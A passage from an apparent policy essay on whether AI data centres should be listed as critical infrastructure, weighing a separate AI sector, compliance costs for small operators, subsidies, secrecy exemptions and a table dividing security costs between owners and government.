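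It is less clear whether AI needs its own critical infrastructure sector. In 2024 the government declined to make space a sector, partly because space was already part of so many others. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual dangers, such as the theft of weights. But AI, like space, is spread across other sectors. According to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*, a witness from an IT industry group said at the April 2026 hearing that data centres were already part of the discussions on critical infrastructure.

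A programme called ANCHOR-CI, which began in July 2026, gives CISA's director authority to add individual companies to existing critical infrastructure sectors, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Adding AI companies this way could deliver many of the benefits of a separate AI sector sooner. A former homeland security official told CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency for AI would start a fight between agencies over control. The lead agency would also need staff and money. A government shutdown in early 2026 halted CISA's work on how data centre failures could spread to fields such as health care.

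### The objections to listing

Security rules take a larger share of revenue from small operators. If compliance cost, say, $2 million a year at every site, the owner of a $30 billion campus would hardly notice, while a local operator with $20 million in revenue would lose a tenth of it. Britain's size thresholds partly solve this. Basing the threshold on the harm from an attack would work better, because even a small room may hold the weights of a dangerous model.

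A more serious objection to listing is that it subsidises companies. In the United States, listing brings federal services that are often free, including threat intelligence and help after an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also let the lead agency coordinate financing and faster permits, which would help companies build data centres whether or not they were well protected. Taxpayers have little reason to pay for guards at some of the world's richest companies. They have more reason to fund threat intelligence, because the government collects it anyway and a warning may save the lives of people other than the companies' shareholders.

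Listing data centres as critical infrastructure may also make it easier to keep information from the public. Since 2002, American law has exempted from freedom-of-information requests the information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. That is right for a map of cable routes, but it would be wrong for a data centre's water use or its record of ignored alarms. Neighbours and customers would also have trouble telling whether a company had good reasons for hiding something. Any sharing of names would need the same limits as a company's own threat files, to protect peaceful critics.

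Listing is worth having for the most important sites if binding duties come with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation does propose audits of physical security and enforceable standards, which are the most valuable part of its plan. The incident-reporting law it wants to apply covers cyberattacks, so Congress would still have to require reports of arson, shootings and break-ins. A reasonable division of the costs would be:

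| Cost | Who should pay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, barriers, tests and failover | The owner, up to a legal minimum and beyond it by choice | It profits from the site, and a minimum stops competitors from undercutting it |
| Extra protection for a substation that mainly serves one campus | The owner | Other electricity customers gain little from it |
| Threat warnings | The government | It already has the intelligence |
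| Air defence | The government | Private owners cannot lawfully provide it |
| War damage | The owner, with public backup only for a fee | Free cover would encourage building in dangerous places |
| Extra police for a large rural campus | The owner, through taxes or a fund the county controls | The campus creates the need |

Company funding for police needs the most care, because a sheriff whose budget depends on one company may find it awkward to investigate that company's guards or protect protesters at its gate. The county should set the payment in advance and decide how to spend it, so that the company cannot threaten to withdraw the money after an arrest it dislikes.
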